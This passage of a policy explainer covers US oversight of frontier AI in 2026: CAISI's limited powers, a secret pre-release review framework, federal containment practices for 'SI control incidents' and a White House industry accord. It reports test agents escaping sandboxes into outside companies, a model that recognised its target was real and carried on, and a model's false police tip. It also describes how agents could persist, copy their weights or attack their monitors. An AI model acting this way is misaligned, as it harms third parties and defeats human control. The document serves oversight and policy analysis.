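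CAISI lacks the powers an inspector needs. It has no right to enter a developer's premises or see its logs, and it can't penalize a developer that refuses. It also can't issue regulations, because Congress hasn't given it that power. No statute establishes CAISI. It began under an executive order that a later president repealed, and it continues because successive commerce secretaries have chosen to keep it.

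It would also need many more people, because checking containment means reading what an agent did at each step. Sayash Kapoor, a researcher on AI evaluation, told the AP that older methods check only the final answer, so a test can appear successful even if the agent made an enormous mistake along the way. For example, an agent might book the right flight without anyone seeing what else it did. Anthropic's review of its own cyber tests covered 141,006 runs. Thirty people could inspect sandboxes before a few important tests and sample the logs afterwards, but could not continuously watch five companies' testing while also running their own tests.

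The House science committee unanimously approved H.R. 9363, the AI Security and Innovation Act, in June 2026. The House Science Committee's *Amendment in the Nature of a Substitute to H.R. 9363* (2026) would establish CAISSI by statute for five years, rename it again, and authorise $20 million a year. Obernolte, who sponsored the bill, proposed an amendment to authorise $100 million but withdrew it; according to Transformer, House rules capped the sum at $20 million. The bill would also address several of this year's problems by letting the director publish evaluations and guaranteeing the director a place in White House discussions of AI policy.

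The same text would give CAISSI's director no "regulatory, rulemaking, or enforcement authority", and developers would still enter agreements voluntarily. It would also bar federal, state and local governments from using what a company shares with CAISSI to regulate the company's related activities. This might make developers more candid, but if a company told CAISSI that its sandbox had failed, no government could use that disclosure to require the company to build a better one.

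## What did the June 2026 executive order and its August testing framework set up?

President Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on 2 June 2026. It directs agencies to strengthen the country's cyber defences and to design a voluntary review of the AI models most capable of hacking. The White House finished the framework for that review two months later and has kept it private. The review takes place shortly before a model's release, while the year's containment failures happened in training runs and in tests that companies and their contractors ran themselves.

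### How the order came about

The administration had promised light regulation of AI, but Anthropic's Mythos model did much to change its position. Anthropic at first withheld Mythos from the public and let a limited group of organisations use it to look for security flaws, according to Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*. In late April the Office of the National Cyber Director, which advises the president on cybersecurity, held two meetings with technology companies and trade groups about such models. Axios' *Trump administration considering safety review for new AI models* (2026) reported that officials were considering a plan to make the Pentagon test AI models that federal, state and local governments use.

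Trump planned to sign an order in May but called off the ceremony, telling reporters he "didn't like certain aspects of it". According to Hindustan Times' *Inside the White House Tussle to Sway Trump on AI*, his chief of staff, Susie Wiles, told others that David Sacks had talked Trump out of signing in a last-minute call. Sacks, a venture capitalist, was the administration's AI czar until March. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent feared that AI-led attacks could cause havoc in the banking system, and he and Wiles urged Trump to sign a slimmed-down version.

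It is unclear how much narrower the signed version was. SiliconANGLE's *Trump signs scaled-back version of AI executive order* (2026) calls it narrower than the order planned for May. But an editor's note to Pompilio's *White House Releases Executive Order on AI* (2026) says the text is nearly identical to a draft that Politico published on 22 May. These accounts can both be true if the changes were few but important, or if Politico had a later draft than the one Trump turned down.

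### What the order tells each agency to do

Most of the order is about defending computers against AI-assisted attacks. The official text, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), gives agencies 30 or 60 days for nearly every task.

| Who leads | Task | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| Committee on National Security Systems | Give priority to defending national security systems | 2 July |
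| Secretary of War | Do the same for the department's own systems | 2 July |
| Secretary of Homeland Security, through the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) | Issue directives to protect civilian federal systems and help others get security tools | 2 July |
| Secretary of the Treasury | Form a clearinghouse, with industry volunteers, to find software flaws and coordinate patches | 2 July |
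| Office of Management and Budget | Look for grant money for AI that detects vulnerabilities | 2 July |
| Office of Personnel Management | Expand the hiring of cybersecurity specialists | 1 August |
| Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and CISA | Build a classified benchmark and design a voluntary framework for developers | 1 August |
| Attorney General | Give priority to prosecuting people who use AI to break into computers | None |

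The order calls CISA's instructions "Binding Operational Directives", but they concern the government's own systems and place no duty on AI developers. Only the benchmark and the framework deal with testing new models.

The agencies must develop a benchmark, a standard set of tasks on which testers score a model, to measure "advanced cyber capabilities" and choose the score at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". The NSA's director decides whether a model is covered after consulting others from the Department of War, the National Cyber Director, the president's science adviser and the head of CISA. The Commerce Department, through NIST, is consulted on the system's design but isn't listed among those consulted on that decision. The order doesn't mention CAISI, which has its own testing agreements with developers.

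The threshold and the benchmark are both secret. Earlier rules used a public threshold, which De Mooy (2026), in *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer*, gives as 10²⁶ floating-point operations, a measure of the computing used to train a model. The European Union uses 10²⁵. A company can calculate how much computing a model will use before training begins, but that amount is only a rough guide to danger, because further training can make a model more capable with little extra computing. A test of hacking ability measures the danger more directly, but a developer that doesn't know the threshold can't predict whether its next model will cross it.

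Under the order's wording, once a model qualifies, its developer may give the government access for up to 30 days before the planned release to "other trusted partners", organisations that get the model early to strengthen the security of critical infrastructure. Many press accounts instead count the 30 days back from public release. If the partners have the model for a month before the public does, the government could first see it about two months before public release.

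### What is known of the August framework

A White House official said on 3 August that the framework had been "complete by the deadline", according to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026). Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had commented on a draft. Forlini's *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (2026) reported that staff presented the document on 4 August to a larger group that included Meta, Microsoft and Nvidia. Officials did not let anyone scan or photograph it, so companies have since had to rely largely on memory.

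What the public knows comes from people who attended or heard about those meetings. Most of it appeared in Axios' *Scoop* (2026) of 4 August:

- A covered model is closed-source, has state-of-the-art capabilities and presents national security risks. The framework does not clearly define the last two terms.
- The framework leaves out open-weight models and says it does not restrict them after release.
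- During the review the models sit in high-security environments, with detailed logs of who uses them and limits on employees' access.
- Officials from several parts of the administration carry out the review.
- The government would rather receive models that are close to release than early versions.

The order does not distinguish between open and closed models, so the exclusion of open models does not come from it. The exclusion spares American open-model developers a review, but it also leaves out Chinese models such as Kimi K3, which worry Washington most. A Chinese company would have little reason to volunteer anyway. In Axios's *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026), one person familiar with the talks said that American companies take part to stay in the government's "good graces".

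A month later, on 9 September, Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported that companies still did not know how to start the process, who would review their models or exactly which models it covered. One source summed up the definition as the government telling developers "you know what I mean". That is hard to reconcile with the order, under which a classified benchmark score is supposed to determine which models are covered. The benchmark may not yet have been in regular use, or officials may have expected developers to come forward before their models were tested.

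The scores, the thresholds and the identities of the trusted partners are also unpublished. De Mooy says that roughly 100 organisations have access and that nobody has published the criteria for choosing them. Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026) adds that it was unclear whether any foreign government would qualify. CBS News reported on 10 September that the framework was still private and that participants did not have to release results or disclose that they had taken part.

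### One model, from benchmark to release

Suppose a company is developing a closed model called Heron. It plans to give Heron to trusted partners on 1 March 2027 and to the public on 1 April. If the framework follows the order, the process runs like this:

1. While Heron is in development, the company can ask the government whether it counts as a covered frontier model. The company may decline to ask.
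2. Officials run the classified benchmark, for which they need access to Heron. The company may decline to provide it. If it agrees, the NSA's director decides whether Heron qualifies, and the government shares its assessment with the company "as appropriate".
3. If Heron qualifies, the company can let the government use it from 30 January, 30 days before the partners receive it. The company may decline, or offer a week, since 30 days is the maximum.
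4. The government examines Heron and may suggest changes. The order attaches no consequence to a bad result, so the company may decline to make them.
5. The company and the government choose the trusted partners together. The company may decline this help and choose its own.
6. On 1 April the company releases Heron. It needs no one's permission.

A company that declined at every step would not violate the order. The order states that nothing in its section on frontier models authorises a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement". This gives developers only limited protection, because it restricts only what agencies can do under that section. Another section preserves the powers that agencies hold under other laws. Ten days after Trump signed the order, the Commerce Department used one of those powers to suspend foreign access to two Anthropic models.

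Declining could therefore be risky. De Mooy thinks companies have probably calculated that resisting the government would hurt them more than complying. The Next Web calls the combination of secret thresholds and a 30-day preview a "de facto gating mechanism". The law firm Ropes & Gray takes a milder view in *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026), which describes the order as voluntary in form but notes the extensive review process it creates. The export-control episode shows that the government can punish a developer. But reporters have not described a case in which it blocked a release under the framework itself, so "gating mechanism" may be too strong a term so far.

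### Whether anyone has used it

One company, OpenAI, has publicly said that it submitted a model. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, said it had sent GPT-6 Astra for government review and called the process productive, according to CBS News. Astra was a natural candidate because it was the first model to reach the highest level of cybersecurity risk on OpenAI's own scale. Altman said little about how thorough the review was or whether it changed anything, and the government has published no account of its own.

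Forlini describes two reviews that look similar but came before the framework existed. The government worked closely with OpenAI before it released GPT-5.6 on 9 July, and Google said on 21 July that it had given officials early access to its 3.5 Flash Cyber model.

In September the White House's Office of the National Cyber Director also asked OpenAI and Anthropic to keep new models from Britain's AISI until the United States had tested them. A senior official described this as the policy for every new frontier model. Politico broke the story, and the Greek news site enikos.gr retold it in *Ο Λευκός Οίκος ζήτησε από τις OpenAI και Anthropic να μην διαθέσουν*. Anthropic had not given AISI Claude Mythos 5.1, which it was offering only to a group of American organisations while it worked with the government on wider access.

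That sequence matches the executive order, under which the government sees a model before other trusted partners do. It suggests Anthropic was following the framework or something close to it, although the company declined to comment on Politico's report. It also shows how firmly the White House presses a voluntary policy. A drawback is that AISI may have less time to find faults before release, though it did test Astra before it came out.

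### Why the framework is secret, and who objects

The administration has given very little explanation. The order classifies the benchmarking process but not the framework, and it does not require anyone to publish the framework. The White House official told Axios that the administration does not intend to share a document with everyone merely because it is unclassified.

Semafor makes a fuller case for secrecy, arguing that the government is hardly hiding anything because "there isn't a ball to hide yet". On this view, the science of AI safety is about as young as aviation was in the 1920s, and no agency can yet certify a model as safe. The framework's practical use is to give the government an early look at what is coming, including hacking methods it would want to keep private anyway. If the threshold were public, a developer might also adjust a model to score just below it.

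Those arguments justify keeping the benchmark secret, but they are weaker for the rest of the document. If the framework contains little, publishing it would reveal little. De Mooy accepts that the technical tests should stay classified and points to a precedent in export control. For decades the government published the encryption key lengths and computer speeds that triggered its rules while keeping its assessment methods secret. It could likewise publish the kinds of capability that lead to a review, the longest a review can last and the ways it can end.

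*Left-right coalition seeks release of White House AI framework* (Gold, 2026), published by Semafor, reports that more than two dozen organisations from the left and the right signed a letter in September asking the White House to publish the framework. Critics of the secrecy disagree about how strictly to regulate AI. Americans for Responsible Innovation, which wants enforceable federal rules, says a rulebook for protecting the public cannot work if only technology companies have read it. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, who fears overregulation, calls the arrangement a "de facto licensing regime". *Cato’s Londoño* (2026), from the libertarian Cato Institute, says a voluntary, unpublished framework won't reassure anyone.

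Small and open-source developers have a more practical worry, which is that customers will prefer closed models that look "government-approved" (Nolan, 2026, *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy*). *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026) makes a similar argument and notes that the August preview largely left open-source developers out. Nolan points out that excluding open models could also help them, because they face fewer regulatory obstacles while they try to catch up. It is too early to tell which effect is larger, but only the companies that attended the meetings know what the government expects.

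### Proposals to strengthen the order

The NSA's director both sets the standard for a covered model and decides which models meet it, so nobody outside the agency is in a position to catch a mistake. On 9 October the Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) proposed that the Defense Department bring in federally funded research centres, such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory and Carnegie Mellon's Software Engineering Institute, as third-party assessors. These centres already have secure facilities and technical staff, and they take no money from the developers whose models they would assess. Federal agencies would still make the final decision.

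Under the second change, NIST would publish criteria for trusted partners after consulting the NSA and CISA. An electricity company could then see how to qualify for early access.

The proposals would make errors and favouritism less likely but would slow the review. They would do less to make it independent of the government, because the research centres depend on the Defense Department for contracts and the NSA is part of that department. De Mooy goes further in protecting developers. Under her proposal, reviews would end on a fixed date, and the company could then release its model unless the government invoked a specific law. Developers would get written reasons and an appeal, and the public would get yearly figures on how many models the government had reviewed and with what results. As written, the order creates no rights that anyone can enforce against the government in court.

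None of these changes would add a duty to contain a model during testing.

### Does the order reach a company's own tests?

The order does not set conditions for tests a company runs on its own machines. It mentions models "under development" once, in a provision that lets a developer ask early whether a model will be covered. An early answer might lead a careful company to strengthen its sandbox, but the order doesn't require this.

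The review's timing is another problem. By the time officials receive Heron on 30 January, the company may have spent months testing the model's ability to hack. The reported preference for nearly finished models makes that period longer. The process would also have missed OpenAI's research prototype in the Hugging Face breach, because the prototype had no release date from which to count back 30 days.

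Nolan reads the reported limits on employees' access as applying to the developer's own staff, who would have to stop or reduce their use of an unreleased model while the government examined it. If she is right, the framework affects internal use, which earlier proposals often overlooked. But the order lists cybersecurity and "insider-risk" protections among the conditions for giving the government access, which suggests that the limits are mainly meant to stop people from leaking or stealing the model. On either reading, the limits restrict who can use the model but not which outside systems it can reach, and they last for 30 days at most.

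The high-security environments could do more to contain models during the government's own tests. Officials will probably run models with their safeguards lowered, as developers do. A well-isolated facility built to prevent theft would also make it harder for a model to escape. It is unknown whether the framework requires that isolation.

The order's only remedy after a model escapes is criminal law. It directs the Attorney General to prioritize cases against people who use AI to enter computers illegally, but it does not change the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act. According to Axios' September report, the framework has no process for companies to publicly report incidents in which an unreleased model causes harm. By contrast, the European Union's AI Act requires developers of the most powerful models to report serious incidents to regulators.

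The federal government has addressed containment in other documents. It issued advice on training and evaluation on 16 October, according to National Law Review. On 3 December the White House announced dates for controls on models that reach systems "in unexpected ways", as part of its accord with six companies, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). The unpublished framework may also cover containment, but developers could ignore that part without penalty because participation is voluntary.

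## What does federal guidance say about containing models in training and evaluation?

*Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training and Evaluation*, the guidance of 16 October 2026, covers the period the executive order leaves out, when a developer is training a model and testing it on its own machines. In it, NIST, the NSA and CISA set out ten voluntary practices, mainly for organisations whose agents work on long tasks with little human supervision. Johnson (2026), in *Federal agencies recommend cyber controls, independent testing for frontier AI systems*, calls it the government's most detailed cybersecurity guidance on securing test sandboxes.

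CISA said the guidance was meant "particularly" for unreleased agents "with reduced safeguards or other high-risk, non-public systems", according to The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices*. That description fits the research prototype in the Hugging Face breach.

The document carries out part of the 2025 AI Action Plan. *AI Incident Management* (Raunak and Cihon, 2026), presented at a NIST workshop in May 2026, quotes the plan's call to add AI to existing incident response practice so that a failing system does as little damage as possible to critical services. ExecutiveGov reports that CAISI also drew on its experience of testing frontier models securely, and that a NIST consortium group on agent monitoring and containment commented on the work.

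### When the AI is the source of the incident

The agencies needed a new term because existing guidance deals with attacks on computer systems. They define an "SI control incident" as an event in which one or more agents take significant "uninstructed" actions that compromise the operator's policies, controls or security measures. These measures, which may be explicit or implicit, set the limits of the task or keep humans in charge. A "near-miss" is an event that falls short of a control incident but creates a foreseeable or imminent risk of one.

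Lawyers writing in National Law Review distinguish control incidents, in which the AI system is the source, from ordinary cybersecurity incidents, in which a system or its information is the target. One event can be both. The July breach was a control incident at OpenAI and a cybersecurity incident at Hugging Face. Other control incidents involve no hacking, such as when an agent makes an unauthorised payment, contacts outsiders without permission or moves machinery it was supposed to leave alone.

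An action is "uninstructed" if neither the operator nor an attacker directed the agent to take it. If an agent obeys a command that a criminal has hidden in a web page, such as "send me your files", the agencies count the action as instructed. This kind of attack is called a prompt injection. The agencies treat a model with a deliberately planted back door the same way. The distinction helps investigators decide whether to look for an attacker or examine the model and its training.

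It is harder to apply on the day of an alert, when staff may not yet know why the agent acted. Anthropic's misconfigured tests are also hard to classify, because one could argue that the models followed their instructions to break into a target and the humans made the mistake. They still seem to count as control incidents, since the agencies' examples include an agent exploiting a weakness that human error introduced, and an implicit rule against attacking real companies surely applied. Claude Opus 4.7's runs are the clearest control incidents of the group, because the model recognised that its target was real and carried on.

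### The ten practices

**Prepare (practices 1 and 2).** The first practice covers technical controls. Developers should limit an agent's permissions and network connections and, where they can, use single-use infrastructure so that nothing an agent leaves behind survives into the next run. They should find and restrict the ways an agent could keep its access or regain it later. The agencies highlight copying the model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) and running the model where nobody is monitoring it. Either could let an agent continue after the developer shuts down the original test. Developers should also attack their own controls before relying on them. They can use AI systems for this, but only where an out-of-scope action could not harm critical systems.

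The second practice is to prepare the organisation and its staff. Developers should score the severity of incidents, hold drills, give outsiders a way to report problems and bring in independent auditors. This practice also includes the risk assessment and leadership's approval before a run, and one assessment can cover several runs.

**Detect (practices 3 and 4).** Developers should define what each agent may do and then monitor the model, the software around it, the machine it runs on and the network. They can also place "canaries", decoys that raise an alarm when an agent goes somewhere it shouldn't. Under practice 4, developers should protect the monitors by denying agents access to the monitoring and its logs, and by treating whatever an agent writes as a possible attack on the monitor reading it.

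**Respond (practices 5 and 6).** Developers should preserve the model's weights, its test environment and tamper-resistant logs, to the extent an investigation needs them. The logs should include actions that the controls rejected, because failed attempts help show what an agent was trying to do. Humans should verify the key facts and use models from a different family as a cross-check, presumably because related models may share the same faults.

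Under practice 6, developers automatically shut down the affected runs and pause similar agents. They revoke any credentials the agents obtained, rebuild compromised systems, and remove back doors and hidden channels between agents. The Vanguard USA adds that shutdown policies should also cover cases where a monitor fails or someone tampers with it.

**Recover (practice 7).** Before restarting, developers should rebuild from verified copies, fix or report the flaws the agent used, and check that monitors, network limits and shutdown switches work. They should confirm that the new controls would have caught the incident, for example by replaying it, and record the remaining risk. If developers carelessly correct a model after an incident in training, they may reinforce the behaviour or teach the model to hide it, so the agencies ask for "training-safe recovery" that does neither.

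Practice 7 would have applied directly to OpenAI's restart on 7 July. The next day, agents escaped again through a different flaw. Replaying the first incident would have tested only the first escape route, so OpenAI might have followed this practice closely and still had a breach.

**Report (practices 8 to 10).** Developers should notify everyone whose systems an agent compromised, including systems it only passed through, and give their responders timelines and transcripts. They should meet any legal duty to report to the government, then voluntarily tell CAISSI and the NSA's Super Intelligence Security Center about control incidents and near-misses. These voluntary reports should focus on what the agent did without permission and why. The last practice is to share details with the public, where appropriate, as early as feasible.

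A NIST slide deck from the May workshop, *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026), separates formal incident reporting from information sharing, in which companies, researchers and governments continually exchange information to learn from one another. Practice 9 gives CAISSI a channel for information sharing and relies on other laws for formal reports.

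### One evaluation, from approval to report

The developer of Heron, the invented model from the previous section, plans to release it in spring 2027. In December 2026 the company wants to run 200 Heron agents for five days against a simulated corporate network, with the model's safeguards lowered. The federal pre-release review has not begun.

1. **Risk assessment.** Staff write down what the agents may touch: the 40 machines in the simulation and one outside address that supplies software. They list what could go wrong, test the shutdown switch and have an independent auditor review the controls.
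2. **Approval.** Senior leaders read the assessment and ask for a second monitor. Once it works, they accept the remaining risk and approve the start.
3. **Near-miss.** On the third day a monitor raises an alert. An engineer has left the gateway's settings open to the test network, and an agent has written that it could change them to reach the internet. The system shuts the agent down before it tries.
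4. **Response.** Staff pause the other 199 agents and preserve the logs. An engineer reads the transcript, and another developer's model helps search the rest. Two more agents had noticed the open settings, but neither had planned to use them.
5. **Recovery.** The company rebuilds the gateway, closes the settings and replays the agent's steps to confirm that the new controls stop them. Leaders record the remaining risk and approve a restart.
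6. **Report.** No outside system was affected, so there is no victim to notify. The company sends CAISSI and the NSA's centre an account of what the agent considered doing and why the settings were open. It later publishes a short version.

If the agent had changed the settings and entered a supplier's server, it would have been a control incident for the company and a cybersecurity incident for the supplier. The company should then have notified the supplier and handed over the relevant transcripts.

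Without risking a penalty under the October document, it could also have skipped the assessment, restarted within the hour and told nobody about the near-miss.

### The objection from the victims' side

The agencies wrote the document mainly for the laboratories, which the co-founder of the security company Mitiga considers its main weakness. In TechRadar's *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, the co-founder counts roughly 30 accounts from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta of agents acting without authorisation during training or evaluation. The co-founder's own wider tally exceeds 80. About half the incidents reached an outside party, and none of those parties was training or evaluating an agent at the time.

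The article argues that a definition that excludes prompt injection doesn't help victims. Whether the agent acted by itself or obeyed a hidden command makes little difference to a company whose files have disappeared. The article also says the four monitoring layers leave out identity, meaning the accounts, tokens and permissions an agent uses to act on other people's services. Under practice 6, a laboratory revokes only the credentials it controls, so the victim has to find and cancel the rest.

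Late notification makes that harder. According to the article, OpenAI notified Australia 84 days after a breach there, and an Anthropic model's false tip to the Philadelphia police went undetected for 72 days. Companies typically keep logs for 90 days, so a victim notified after three months may have no logs of the incident left to examine.

Mitiga is a security vendor and may gain if companies monitor agents more closely, but the point about the dates is still serious. The criticism of the document's scope is less persuasive. Guidance for laboratories can protect outsiders by preventing escapes, and practice 8 calls for laboratories to tell the people affected, though the guidance is voluntary. The article also praises the document as the first joint government attempt to bring incident response to this kind of failure.

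NIST plans guidance that would fill part of the gap. According to MeriTalk's *NIST Outlines AI Incident-Response Road Map*, NIST intends to update its general incident guidance. One part of the update would cover cybersecurity incidents involving AI, and a possible second part would cover misuse, malfunction and other unintended actions. NIST also plans to examine how organisations should log what AI systems do. In a March report on monitoring AI after release, NIST (2026) had already recorded repeated calls for more guidance, including on incident monitoring.

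### Why a containment standard is hard to write

An engineer can contain an ordinary infected computer by disconnecting it. Participants in the May workshop pointed out that this may not stop an agent, which can work through several tools and online services at once. ExecutiveGov's *NIST Identifies AI Incident Response and Security Gaps* reports that they were interested in containment based on an agent's permissions, wherever it uses them. Such a standard would have to cover accounts on services that the developer doesn't own, and checking compliance would be much harder than checking that a machine is disconnected.

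Participants also warned that ordinary security tools may not detect a change in a model's behaviour, and that agents may fail faster than people can respond. A standard that relied on a human to approve each shutdown could therefore be too slow. Automatic shutdown is faster, but false alarms would interrupt tests, which might tempt staff to make the monitors less sensitive.

The same model can also act differently under similar conditions, which makes incidents hard to reproduce and a test with no incidents hard to interpret. If each agent had a one in 1,000 chance of escaping, a trial with 100 agents would still have no escapes about 90% of the time (0.999^100 ≈ 0.905). To show with 95% confidence that the rate was below one in 1,000, a developer would need about 3,000 runs without an escape. Even if the true rate were just below that limit, launching 10,000 agents would result in nearly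 ten escapes on average.

Even that calculation is valid only if the agents act independently. In July they shared messages and files, so one agent's discovery could help hundreds of others. A more capable model would also need new trials, because its predecessor's record provides little evidence about flaws that only the new model can find.

A standard could instead set a threshold for harm, but the threshold might be far too high. *The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025) sorts incidents into three degrees. The mildest, "deviation", covers events that cause some harm but less than the economic damage that federal agencies use to identify a national-level event. Based on what the companies have disclosed, the summer's breaches would probably all count as deviations, so a rule triggered by national-level damage would have missed them.

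### What would turn the practices into a rule

A rule would need requirements that an inspector could measure, someone to inspect and a penalty. Some practices are already close to being measurable.

| Subject | What an inspector could check | What a rule would have to settle |
|---|---|---|
| Network limits | Whether the gateway's log shows traffic only to approved addresses | Which outside connections are acceptable |
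| Shutdown | How long a drill takes from alert to pause | The longest acceptable delay |
| Evidence | Whether the logs are complete and out of the agents' reach | How long to keep them |
| Risk assessment | Whether leaders approved one before the run | How much risk they may accept |
| Notification | When the developer told the victim | The deadline, and which incidents count as "significant" |

The risk assessment entry is the hardest to verify. An inspector can confirm that leaders signed a document, but not that they were "satisfied with the risk." Leaders who want a test result quickly may also be satisfied too easily.

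Independent auditors could do some of the inspections, and the agencies already recommend them. But in a voluntary scheme, the developer chooses the auditor and decides what to do about the findings. A rule would give the auditor a right to see the logs and a duty to report serious failures to an agency. It would also need a civil penalty or a power to stop the tests, and NIST cannot create either by revising the document.

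Contracts may give the practices some force in the meantime. The lawyers in National Law Review expect the new definitions to appear in contracts, insurance questionnaires and demands for evidence in lawsuits. An insurer could refuse to cover a laboratory that had never tested its shutdown switch. But the same lawyers advise companies to consider having counsel direct incident investigations, which can keep the findings confidential under legal privilege. Confidentiality protects the company in court but could leave the public and other laboratories knowing less.

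There is a good case for keeping the practices flexible for now. NIST published the document in October, five months after its workshop, which is less time than a regulation ordinarily spends in review and public comment. Engineers are still working out what agents can do, and a rule that specified the design of a sandbox could soon force companies to maintain controls that no longer worked. Some of the practices, such as training-safe recovery, may be research problems more than procedures that any developer could reliably follow today.

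Nobody can audit a practice without a measure. Two laboratories could both claim to follow the document even if one paused its agents within a minute and the other took a day, and an outsider would have no agreed standard by which to fault the slower one. Time alone won't fix this. NIST's guidance on computer incidents goes back to 1991, according to *800-61 and potential updates for AI cybersecurity incidents* (Nelson, 2026), but the current edition, *Incident Response Recommendations* (Nelson, Rekhi and colleagues, 2025), is still voluntary for organisations outside government.

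A rule could reconcile the two positions by setting time limits for the response and leaving the sandbox's design to engineers. A regulator could require every developer to set a limit like OpenAI's 30 minutes for severe alerts, prove in drills that it can meet that limit, and notify victims by a fixed deadline. An inspector could then check how long a company took to stop its agents, even if they had escaped through an unknown flaw.

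## What have the AI companies promised the White House?

Six companies have promised President Trump that they will keep their models from breaking into other systems. Their leaders signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September 2026, 17 days before the October practices came out. Unlike those practices, which are advice to any developer, the accord commits named companies to particular steps. But it has no legal force, and the White House announced no penalties when it published dates for some of those steps on 3 December.

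### What the companies signed

*Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) lists the signatories: Sundar Pichai of Google, Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Elon Musk of xAI, Jensen Huang of the chipmaker Nvidia, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. All four developers whose models broke into outside companies during tests signed. Microsoft, which has a testing agreement with CAISSI, did not sign, and neither did the testing firm Irregular, which was involved in several of the failures. The accord therefore applies to Irregular's machines only through the developers that hire it.

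The text fills a single page. The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026) quotes most of it. Each company agreed to do four things:

1. Run internal controls that monitor its models' capabilities and alignment "during training and deployment", in areas such as cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats. The controls should also ensure that the models "do not hack or access technical systems in unintended ways".
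2. Give an internal team the job of checking that the controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
3. Work with an independent external auditor or evaluator, who also assesses whether the controls work.
4. Assign an independent committee of the board of directors to oversee the work, receive reports from the internal teams and the auditors, and see that the company fixes what they find.

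The accord does not establish a government-appointed auditor or a single testing method, according to Business Standard's *US AI accord*. Each company therefore chooses its own auditor, and one auditor might approve a sandbox that another would fail. The companies agreed to meet regularly to set standards and best practices, which could narrow those differences.

Trump told reporters that the accord was morally binding. He also signed it, but all four commitments apply to the companies. The signatories accepted that "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations" as the technology develops, and said they would carry them out whether or not the law required it.

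### How close the promise comes to containment

The clause on hacking is the closest the developers have publicly come to promising the government that they will contain their models. It mentions training and deployment but not testing, so a company could argue that it doesn't cover safety evaluations. That reading would be strained, because the words about hacking aren't limited to any stage, and Mascellino links them to the incidents that Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI had disclosed. Because the clause mentions training, it is also broader than a rule on evaluations alone and would have covered OpenAI's training runs in May.

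The word "ensure" is harder to interpret. Taken literally, it commits companies to a result that no developer can guarantee, so a company could follow every one of the October practices and still break its promise. If the signatories meant only that they would try hard, the promise is realistic, but someone has to decide how much effort is enough. The accord leaves that decision mostly to the companies and the auditors they choose.

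The White House's December statement describes the aim slightly differently, as keeping models from reaching systems "in unexpected ways". An escape can be unintended but still expected, and after July, developers should expect some of their hacking agents to try to get out. The change may only be loose drafting, but an auditor would need to know which word applies.

### The Super Intelligence Force

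On 4 October Trump announced the Super Intelligence Force, a task force to coordinate the government's work on AI. Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026) names Clayton as its leader and lists three other members: Andrew Ferguson, chairman of the Federal Trade Commission; Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer; and Scott Kupor, director of the Office of Personnel Management. They report to Trump and his chief of staff.

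None of the four comes from CISA or from the Commerce Department, which houses CAISSI. *White House AI task force faces expertise, partnership challenges* (Geller, 2026) points out CISA's absence. The task force is supposed to work with operators of critical infrastructure, which is a large part of CISA's job, and CISA helped write the October practices on containment.

According to El Cronista's *What is Trump’s ‘Super Intelligence Force’?*, Trump's post did not explain what authority the task force would have, and nothing released at the time gave it a role in enforcing the accord. Its members can use the powers of their own agencies. Ferguson's commission, for example, can investigate and sue companies, but no statute authorizes the task force itself to write rules or fine developers.

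The task force held its first official meeting on 15 October and commissioned a report on AI risks from the President's Council of Advisers on Science and Technology, a panel of outside experts. One of the report's three subjects is "model control and accountability", where containment would most naturally belong. NDTV's *Trump's AI Task Force To Commission Report On Technology's Risks*, citing the White House account of the meeting, reports that the task force will also develop ways for laboratories to warn the government early about breaches, hacks and jailbreaks (tricks that get around a model's safeguards). It will also set up a committee on law enforcement and consumer protection that includes the Justice Department and the FTC. The members did not discuss new laws or rules.

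The task force's own report on the risks and opportunities of AI is due in 120 days, according to press reports cited in Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026). Counted from Trump's announcement, that means 1 February 2027. But Gold (2026), in *White House’s AI task force gets to work*, writes that the 120 days began when the force adopted its charter on 15 October, which would make the report due on 12 February. The later date is probably right. Either date would be too late for a recommendation in the report to lead to a containment rule before 2027.

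### The dates announced in December

Members of the task force met the signatories on 3 December. SpaceX attended for xAI, which it now owns. The White House then published a statement with dates for parts of the accord. CNA quotes several passages from the statement. *US Tech Companies to Introduce AI Oversight Standards by 2027* (2026), from the Russian state outlet Sputnik, has a longer quotation about the technical controls.

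| Due | What the companies said they would do | What they could still lack on that date |
|---|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | Form an internal team to monitor model safety | Any findings from the team |
| 31 December 2026 | Hire an external auditor | The auditor's first report |
| 31 December 2026 | Announce "a roadmap and timeline" for technical controls | The controls |
| 31 January 2027 | Have minimum internal standards for their controls | A measure that outsiders can check |
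| 31 January 2027 | Aim to have a board committee meet and review compliance | A published result |

The roadmap matters most for containment because it covers the controls meant to keep models out of other systems. But by the end of December, a company only has to announce when it will introduce those controls, so a roadmap that scheduled them for 2028 would meet the deadline.

The order of the dates also makes the January review less useful. A company could hire its auditor on 31 December, leaving one month to examine its controls before the board committee meets. The minimum standards are due on the day of the meeting, so directors might be reviewing compliance with standards the company adopted that day. They would probably learn more if the meeting were later.

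According to the White House statement, each company "will aim to" have its board committee meet by the end of January. Some press accounts make the promises sound firmer than they are. The News International's *Trump administration’s latest AI move puts six major tech companies on clock* (2026), for example, reports that the committees must meet by then. The signatories made a firmer promise on the minimum standards, to which they "committed".

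### If a company misses a date

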